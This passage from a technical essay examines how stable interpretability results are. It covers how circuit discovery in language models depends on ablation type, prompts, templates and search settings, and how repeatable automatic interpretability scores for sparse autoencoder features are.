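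Researchers also disagree about matched partner prompts. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as probably the best of the older methods, because a partner that shares most of its words with the original is unlikely to confuse the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation because it gives more complete circuits. If part of a circuit has the same activation on both partners, swapping the activations changes nothing, and the search misses that part. The paper reports that patching between partners made good scores easier to get but led to less satisfying circuits. By the sorting test, this is a difference in the measurand, because we can state in words what the partner prompt holds fixed. Mueller and colleagues give an example in which the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random one, so the task becomes choosing the right name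 over a random name rather than producing the right name.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention, where the data determine the size of the dose. On this view, the same method can give two prompts different doses. Later components may also compensate for an ablation, which makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Naming the method would then not fully define the measurand, and an author would also have to report how far the activations moved.

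If an author considers mean and resample ablation equally reasonable, the spread between the two scores belongs in the uncertainty budget. Suppose the scores are 87% and 75% (again invented). Treating every value in between as equally plausible gives a half-width of 6 points and a standard uncertainty of $6/\sqrt{3} \approx 3.5$ points. With 10,000 prompts, this is about nine times the sampling error and accounts for nearly all of the total uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the right value lies between the two scores. If Li and Janson are correct that both methods exaggerate the damage from ablation, the right value could lie outside that range.

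## How much does a discovered circuit depend on the prompts and the search settings?

An ablation test scores a circuit that has already been chosen. Most circuits now come from search algorithms, and the same algorithm can return different edges when a researcher changes the prompts or the settings. A faithfulness score doesn't include this uncertainty in the set of edges.

### From one prompt to a set of edges

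Méloux and colleagues start from the effect of one edge on one prompt. Let $M_e(x)$ be the activation that edge $e$ carries when the model reads prompt $x$, and let $Y$ be the performance measure, such as the logit difference. The effect of swapping in the activation from the corrupted partner $x_{\text{corr}}$ is

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big).$$

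The effect for a given pair of prompts has no sampling error, since two runs of the model determine it exactly. Uncertainty arises when the search estimates the mean effect from a finite sample of prompts.

The estimate's uncertainty depends on how much the effect varies across prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 small on two tasks, then divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect across prompts by the absolute value of its mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often about 0.5 for the exact effects and often exceeded 1 for the approximate scores from edge attribution patching (EAP). The exact effects vary because an edge matters more to the model on some prompts than on others, and the additional variation in the EAP scores comes from the approximation.

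The coefficient of variation (CV) describes the spread across single prompts, so the mean score can be precise even when the CV is above 1. The mean over $N$ independent prompts has a relative standard error of $\text{CV}/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 prompts, this is 5% for exact scores and 10% for EAP, taking their CVs as 0.5 and 1. If the search's cut-off lies 10% below an edge's true mean score, a search with 100 prompts would wrongly drop that edge about 2% of the time using exact scores and 16% of the time using EAP. With 1,000 prompts, the EAP figure falls below 0.1%. Sampling noise should therefore mostly affect edges close to the cut-off, and how much a circuit changes depends on how many edges are near it. These figures leave out any constant error in EAP's approximation.

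### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much the circuit would change with another sample of prompts. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the dataset 100 times, reran the whole EAP-IG search on each resample, and compared pairs of the resulting circuits by Jaccard index.

They used GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", which uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" that the model should continue with a number above 41. Besides the bootstrap, they ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean overlap in each case.

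| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
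| Subject–verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| **Published average** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

If two circuits have the same number of edges, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.79 means about 88%.

The published averages don't cover the same cases, because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap mean is even lower. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement also deserve little weight, because the circuit found with the bootstrap settings is a single edge, which the search found every time.

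The bootstrap figure is the lowest, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the particular edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording. This is hard to reconcile with what a bootstrap does. It imitates drawing a fresh dataset of the same size from the same source, so fresh datasets should vary about as much as bootstrapped ones, or more if their sources differ.

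Circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's, suggests another explanation. For the instruct model on the indirect object task, it averaged 0.69 under the bootstrap and 0.22 on new datasets. Resampling didn't cause the high error, because the circuit from the original, unresampled data also has an error of 0.69. The original and generated datasets must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in size or in how uniform the prompts are, and either difference could also raise the overlap. The low bootstrap figures are good evidence that circuits from the original data are unstable, but not that paraphrasing matters less than sampling.

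Circuit size also complicates the comparison between models. GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit has about 20 edges, while the Llama ones have about seven. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for a stable circuit. In a 100-edge circuit, the same change lowers it only to 0.98. The smaller size of the Llama circuits may therefore explain part of the apparent decline in stability from GPT-2 to Llama.

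For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes cluster around more than one value. That would happen if there were several distinct circuits and each resample found one of them, but a few borderline edges being included or excluded together would produce much the same pattern.

### One score, many circuits

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the search. They tried four ways of approximating an edge's effect: EAP, two versions of EAP-IG (one follows a path of inputs, the other a path of internal activations), and "clean-corrupted", which averages the slope at the two endpoints only. They also varied the score aggregation and the type of ablation. The table below shows the results for the instruct model on the indirect object task. Its last column compares each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

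| Edge score | Aggregation | Ablation | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap with median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | counterfactual | 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | counterfactual | 12 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | counterfactual | 6 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | counterfactual | 7 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Clean-corrupted | sum | counterfactual | 9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
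| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 7 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean by position | 6 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Five of the seven settings have the same error, but their circuits range from a perfect match with the median circuit to almost no overlap with it. Someone who reran the search with different settings and checked only the error would not notice that the circuit had changed.

The shared score is also bad, since each of the five circuits disagrees with the model on 69% of prompts. One plausible reason the scores match is that three to twelve edges are too few to have any effect. If so, the score would describe the model with nearly everything ablated, whichever edges survive. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. If it also had an error of 0.69, the score would contain no information about the edges.

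Circuits with equally good scores can also differ in their edges. For GPT-2 small on the same task, plain EAP found 12 edges and the activation version of EAP-IG found five. Both circuits had an error of 0.10, but their overlaps with the median circuit were 0.39 and 0.04. Many sets of edges can produce the same error rate, especially if the model has redundant routes to the answer.

The score can also change while the circuit stays the same. Two rows of the table contain the same six edges but have errors of 0.69 and 0.82, because the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit differently in each case.

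When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, but together these used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Of those edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent, from one of the last MLPs to the output, appeared in 91.5%. These frequencies are more informative than an average overlap because they show which edges a reader can rely on. The circuits seem to have a small core of recurring edges and a large set that varies from circuit to circuit, although an edge could also recur because of a bias common to all the search settings.

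Changing the algorithm has a larger effect. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. For each circuit, they took the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. This suggests that the choice of method can influence a circuit more than the choice of task.

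How much a circuit varies between prompts also depends on the size of the parts being compared. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLPs in a single prompt's circuit were also in the task's circuit, across models and tasks. For individual MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%. A circuit can therefore have roughly the same heads and MLPs on every prompt while the neurons inside those MLPs differ. But the agreement on heads and MLPs is partly uninformative, since EAP-IG tends to select the same MLPs for every task.

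### Changing the strength of the corruption

With noise ablation, researchers must choose how much noise to add to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the model's input. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the relative spread in their overlap was greatest at about 0.2.

Weak noise picks out the edges that respond to small deviations in the input, while strong noise picks out those that respond when little of the input survives. Because an author can describe this difference in words, the general strength of the noise belongs in the definition of the measurand. There is no comparable reason to prefer an amplitude of 0.2 to one of 0.15, so the spread in results over a narrow range of amplitudes belongs in the uncertainty budget. An author working near 0.2 should expect that entry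 to be large.

### A more principled way to score edges

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG weights its slopes. If $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $M$ is the performance measure, the score is the activation's total change times the average slope:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}.$$

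This gives every step the same weight, even though the activation may hardly move in one step and jump in the next. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each slope by the distance the activation moves while that slope applies:

$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

In their small example, the difference reverses a ranking. The output is the sum of two branches, and the input moves from 0 to 3 in three equal steps.

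| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the activation in each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slope of the output in each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect of ablating the branch | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |

The first branch changes most where its changes don't affect the output. Integrated gradients still weight that change by the average slope, so the first branch scores higher even though it is less important. Conductance scores each branch by its true effect.

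Wu and colleagues prove that this holds for any output that is a sum of separate branches. In a transformer, the components in each layer add their outputs to a shared total, but later layers transform that total nonlinearly. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try conductance, but it doesn't guarantee that conductance ranks a real model's edges correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. They took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsets of 1,000, and ran both CEAP and EAP-IG on each subset. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets more than EAP-IG's did, or about equally. Four subsets give only six pairs, which aren't independent because each circuit belongs to three of them, so a small gap in any one comparison is weak evidence. The pattern across many models, tasks and prompt templates is better evidence. CEAP didn't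 consistently improve faithfulness. Wu and colleagues attribute this to ablating the excluded edges, which takes the model off the path along which either method computed its scores.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons separately for each template, the fixed wording into which a generator inserts names or nouns, because they had found that circuits depend heavily on it. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits depended on the template in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M across the three tasks.

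They also tested circuits from two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", on each other's prompt. The two circuits each had more than 700 edges, and their Jaccard index was 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The senators circuit instead gave the wrong form 0.22 more. The transfer went fairly well in the other direction: on the senators prompt, the teachers circuit gave the right form 0.26 more probability, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

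Averaging over templates could therefore produce a circuit that describes none of them well. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. They also conclude that an intervention on a known circuit may fail on an unfamiliar template. They then checked whether the circuits for different templates merge in sparse models, which are trained with most weights at zero to make circuits smaller. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one coding task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another. The overlap between different tasks also rose, by an amount comparable to the first increase, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

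Evidence from a different method supports the template effect. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits from a single run of the model, without replacing any activations. Their circuits for indirect object prompts clustered by prompt structure. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. The team links these differences to different mechanisms for identifying the right name.

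### Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues are sceptical of inferring mechanisms from edges. Their 75 circuits come from a task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They kept this layout fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They drew three independent sets of prompts for each band.

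The search algorithm, ACDC, removes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold. Methods that rank edges one by one, such as EAP-IG, can select edges that don't connect to each other, and ACDC avoids this problem. In the larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. The instability described below therefore affects circuits that do the task well.

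| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023–0.042) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024–0.041) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010–0.022) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003–0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008–0.030) |

Word frequency does affect which edges the search selects, since none of the intervals include zero. But redrawing prompts from the same band changes the circuit far more than switching bands does. Without the within-band column, a researcher could easily have taken an overlap of 0.37 in Pythia-1.4B as proof that rare and common words use different circuits. (The decline with model size is partly a matter of circuit size. The search keeps 31% of the edges in Pythia-70M and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B, so two random sets of edges would overlap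 by 0.18 in the first model and 0.01 in the second.)

To test whether the edges found in only one band help that band in particular, the team then added them to the core edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Only 1–2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the core edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised, but the differences between them are mostly by-products of the search.

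To check that the procedure could have found specialisation if it existed, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules that rely on separate components, and the procedure did detect the difference. Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the added edges, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The team's explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

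Méloux and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". Given these results, the two could easily report different edges, but measuring overlap can't establish whether their conclusions about the mechanism would differ.

The same objection applies to Wu and colleagues, whose evidence for template-specific circuits is mostly low overlap, but their case is stronger than the one for word frequency. Circuits for the same template were highly similar, so the near-zero overlap between groups can't be ordinary search noise. Changing the template also changes the problem more than changing the words does. In "The senators like to watch television shows and" the noun that governs the verb is near the start, while in "The teachers the parent" it is the last word, so the model has to get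 the information from different positions. Franco and colleagues' finding about signals also supports template-specific circuits. The evidence still lacks a systematic transfer test, which would score each template's circuit on every other template instead of using a single pair of prompts.

### What better estimators can reduce

For an average edge score, the separate contributions are easy to write down. Suppose a researcher uses $T$ templates with $n$ prompts each. If the edge's mean effect varies between templates with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and the scores for single prompts vary within a template with standard deviation $\sigma_P$, then

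$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tn}.$$

Using more prompts per template reduces the second term. So does a better scoring method, because random approximation error is part of $\sigma_P$. Neither changes the first term. In an invented example with all quantities expressed as shares of the edge's mean score, $\sigma_T = 0.3$ and $\sigma_P = 1$.

| Design | Standard uncertainty of the mean score |
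|---|---|
| 4 templates, 250 prompts each | 0.153 |
| Same, with a better estimator ($\sigma_P = 0.5$) | 0.151 |
| 4 templates, 2,500 prompts each | 0.150 |
| 16 templates, about 63 prompts each | 0.081 |

Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over more templates reduces uncertainty far more than improving the estimator or collecting ten times as many prompts, but only for the average across templates. If the model really uses different circuits for different templates, it is better to report one circuit per template and name the template in the claim.

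For a claim about a single template, the second term matters most, and a better scoring method such as CEAP may be worth the effort. Repeating the search also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges selected in at least two of their three draws, and accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

Settings such as the threshold need separate treatment because more data can't determine them. Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but changed the share of the accuracy gain that carried over to other bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. A list of edges would therefore need a much larger allowance for the threshold than a claim about what the edges do.

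All of this concerns one trained model and doesn't establish whether another model has the same circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that heads attending to the previous token develop at similar times across training seeds of the Pythia models, but that their positions are less consistent.

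## How repeatable are automatic scores of how interpretable a feature is?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have one language model write an explanation of each feature. A second model uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions gives the explanation's autointerpretability score. Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs and to pick features for closer study. Both uses depend on a second run giving similar scores.

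### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the pipeline:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
2. Choose passages that activate the feature. They use 40 passages of 32 tokens each and mark the activating tokens.
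3. Give these to the explainer, a language model that writes a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to the scorer, another language model, along with other passages. The scorer predicts which of them activate the feature. In their comparisons of methods, they use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Every step involves a choice that could change the score. For example, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the most strongly activating passages tend to be concise and specific but miss weaker activations, while those based on the whole range of activations can be too broad.

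The score also depends on both the feature and its explanation, and the two effects are difficult to separate, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A low score could mean that the feature has no simple meaning, or that it has one the explainer missed.

### Four ways to grade an explanation

- **Simulation:** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
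- **Detection:** The scorer sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating. The score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.
- **Fuzzing:** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is again an AUROC.
- **Purity:** The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation, and the unclear cases are dropped. The score is the average precision, which is high if the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express the concept.

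### Changing one choice at a time

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores change when someone reruns the pipeline differently. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Google's Gemini Flash normally wrote the explanations, based on the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it did all the scoring. Each experiment aimed for about 250 active features and varied one thing.

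| Source of variation | What changed |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (mixed text, also the SAEs' training data), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten passages, each from a feature's 100 most strongly activating ones |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | The original explanation or one of three rewordings |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, ReLU, or Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) |

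Their main measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' long-run scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repetitions. The two are equal when the ICC is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good, though Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that the value needed depends on the intended use.

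The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

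Rewording an explanation hardly affects simulation or detection scores, but drawing new passages changes all four scores a lot. One Pythia feature got nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the explanations agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

### Few passages per score

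The scores are probably unstable partly because each one uses so little text. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages with yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within one draw on Pythia, the standard deviation across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical feature differed from the average by about one answer in twenty. That leaves only small differences between features for a second draw to reproduce.

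Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many passages. If all the scatter between draws came from the choice of passages, using that many would reduce $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ to a tenth and raise the ICC for detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.68. The gain would be smaller if some of the scatter comes from changes in the explanation. van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary the number of passages.

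Simulation may have the same problem. The written definition compares activations token by token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If the score is a correlation over ten passages, a worthless explanation's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 by chance alone. The observed standard deviations within draws on Pythia were 0.21 to 0.35.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of variation. However, their average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, so there may have been little for the score to measure in their setup. When Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 explanations, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

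### A shift that all features share

The negative ICCs for draws need explaining, since a share of variance can't be below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret them as rankings "less consistent than chance", but the average scores in each draw suggest another cause.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
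| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If each feature's passages were an independent random draw, averages over some 240 features would vary by only about 0.02. The observed averages vary far more, and in nearly the same pattern for two different models, so something must have changed for all features at once. The code may have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list and shown them in the same order. Any bias in the scorer, such as giving higher scores to earlier passages, would then shift all the scores together. Shuffling the passages separately for each feature would test this.

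A shared shift also distorts the ICC. For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used a version called ICC(1), which assumes that no such shift exists. Liljequist and colleagues show that if there is one, with variance $\sigma_c^2$ across $k$ repetitions, ICC(1) actually estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2 - \sigma_c^2/k},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_v^2$ is the remaining noise. This can be negative even when the features do differ. They recommend reporting two other versions instead: one for absolute agreement, which counts the shift as error, and one for consistency, $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2)$, which ignores it.

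A rough estimate of consistency from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs is about 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia, and about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity on Apertus. Repeatability is still poor, but not worse than chance. The shift in scores between draws matters to anyone who quotes a simulation score of 0.5 as an absolute value, but it largely cancels when two features are compared on the same draw.

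### Steady averages and reshuffled rankings

Apart from those shifts in simulation and purity, average scores were fairly steady, but the lists of top-scoring features varied much more. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws and between 0.66 and 0.69 across corpora.

van der Ben and colleagues compared the top $k$ features from two runs by Jaccard index and divided the result by its approximate value for random lists, $k/(2N-k)$, where $N$ is the number of features. For the top ten of 239 features this chance value is 0.021, equivalent to about 0.4 shared features. Converted back into shared features, the Pythia results are as follows.

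| Score | Shared top-ten features, two draws | Shared top-ten features, two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 | 7 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 9 |
| Fuzzing | 2.3 | 3 |
| Purity | 0.7 | 9 |

With detection scores, about one of the ten best features from one draw would, on average, also be in the top ten of the next. The interval for this overlap includes chance level.

An average can be steady while the ranking isn't because independent errors mostly cancel over hundreds of features, but each feature's place in the ranking depends on its own error. Features at the top tend to be the ones whose errors happened to be positive. If a feature scores $s$ and the average is $\bar s$, its expected score on a new draw is roughly

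$$\bar s + \text{ICC} \times (s - \bar s).$$

Detection scores on Pythia average 0.62 with an ICC of 0.18, so we would expect a feature that scores 0.75 to score only about 0.64 next time. Anyone who picks features by score for steering or circuit analysis should therefore average each feature's score over several draws before ranking, then report scores from passages not used in the selection.

The top ten features can change even when the ICC is good. On Pythia, detection scores had an ICC of 0.75 between the two explainers, but the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Ties may be part of the reason, since scores come in steps of 0.05 and many features have the same score, which makes their order arbitrary.

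### Which differences are noise?

As with ablations, a spread between options belongs in the uncertainty budget if nobody can say in plain words what one option includes that another leaves out.

By that test, draws and paraphrases are noise. The estimate of the paraphrase component may be too low, though, because Gemini Flash both reworded the explanations and scored them. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the explanations for Pythia instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the ICC for detection stayed above 0.8.

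The explainer is harder to classify. If the claim is about the feature, differences in score between two explainers of similar ability are noise. But Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers get higher scores, so a weak explainer biases the result downwards. If the claim is about the explanations, for example in a published collection, the explainer is part of what is being measured.

Differences between corpora can reflect how a feature actually behaves. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code, with simulation scores between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four. It may represent infection in general. Another feature got explanations about products and services on the Pile and about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia. Its simulation score was 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia. The feature may do something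 different in encyclopedic text, or the explainer may have seen an unhelpful set of passages.

van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because they also find poor repeatability between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They also found that scores changed about as much between similar corpora as between dissimilar ones, which is what noise would produce. The evidence on the Pile and C4 alone is weaker than it first appears. They cite a top-ten overlap of 0.68 times chance for simulation between these two, but their appendix lists that number as Pythia's average over all pairs of the four corpora, with an interval from 0 to 2.63.

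Changing the corpus also changes every passage, so the corpus component includes some of the noise that comes from drawing new passages. Running the pipeline on two separate samples of the Pile would show how much. But the corpus comparison also understates real differences between kinds of text, because it covers only features that were active in all four corpora (190 of 258 on Pythia) and so leaves out the most specialised ones.

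### Does method outweigh architecture?

To compare the sources, van der Ben and colleagues estimated a variance component for each. The table gives each source's percentage share of the variance, with 95% intervals, from their appendix.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 (29–48) | 50 (46–54) | 5 (4–7) | 4 (2–6) | 2 (1–5) |
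| Pythia, detection | 60 (47–72) | 20 (16–24) | 11 (6–18) | 8 (5–12) | 1 (0–3) |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 (32–68) | 11 (10–13) | 11 (8–15) | 29 (15–46) | 0 (0–2) |
| Pythia, purity | 24 (20–28) | 63 (57–68) | 7 (5–9) | 7 (5–10) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 (31–48) | 47 (43–52) | 5 (4–7) | 5 (3–8) | 3 (1–5) |
| Apertus, detection | 46 (37–57) | 17 (15–19) | 9 (7–10) | 13 (8–20) | 15 (9–23) |
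| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 (17–44) | 8 (8–9) | 6 (5–7) | 57 (38–80) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, purity | 23 (20–26) | 62 (56–68) | 9 (7–11) | 5 (4–7) | 1 (1–3) |

Some numbers in the paper's main text differ from those in the table. For simulation on Pythia, the text gives the share for draws as 59% instead of 50%, which is outside the table's interval. For purity on Pythia, it gives the share for draws as 67% instead of 63%. For detection on Apertus, it gives 50% for corpus and 11% for architecture, instead of 46% and 15%. The text's numbers accompany a chart of the same decomposition, and the paper describes no separate analysis that would explain the differences. The table is the safer source because it includes intervals, but the main conclusion is the same with either set of numbers.

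Each share is a fraction of the variance assigned to the five sources, so a corpus share of 60% does not mean 60% of all the variation in scores. The five shares in each row add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for lasting differences between features, although the written model includes a term for them.

The comparison to architecture has a more serious problem. Changing the corpus or draw rescores the same features, so those components can include every change in an individual feature's score, but different SAEs have different features, so the architecture component can only reflect differences between average scores. The published numbers fit this reading. For simulation on Pythia, combining the within-feature variance from the four pipeline experiments with the variance of the three architecture averages gives shares of roughly 41, 46, 5, 5 and 2%, close to those in the table.

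People usually compare SAE designs by their average scores, so how far each choice moves the average matters more. On Pythia, the gaps between the highest and lowest averages were as follows:

| Source | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4) | 0.14 | 0.033 |
| Draw (5) | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Paraphrase (4) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Architecture (3) | 0.15 | 0.021 |

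The comparison is rough because the size of each gap depends on the number of conditions (in brackets). For simulation, architecture changes the average score about as much as the corpus does, and for detection, it changes the average more than the draws do. The method clearly affects individual features' scores more than architecture does, but the results for averages are mixed. Comparing scores from two papers with different pipelines remains risky, but comparing two SAEs under one pipeline avoids much of the problem.

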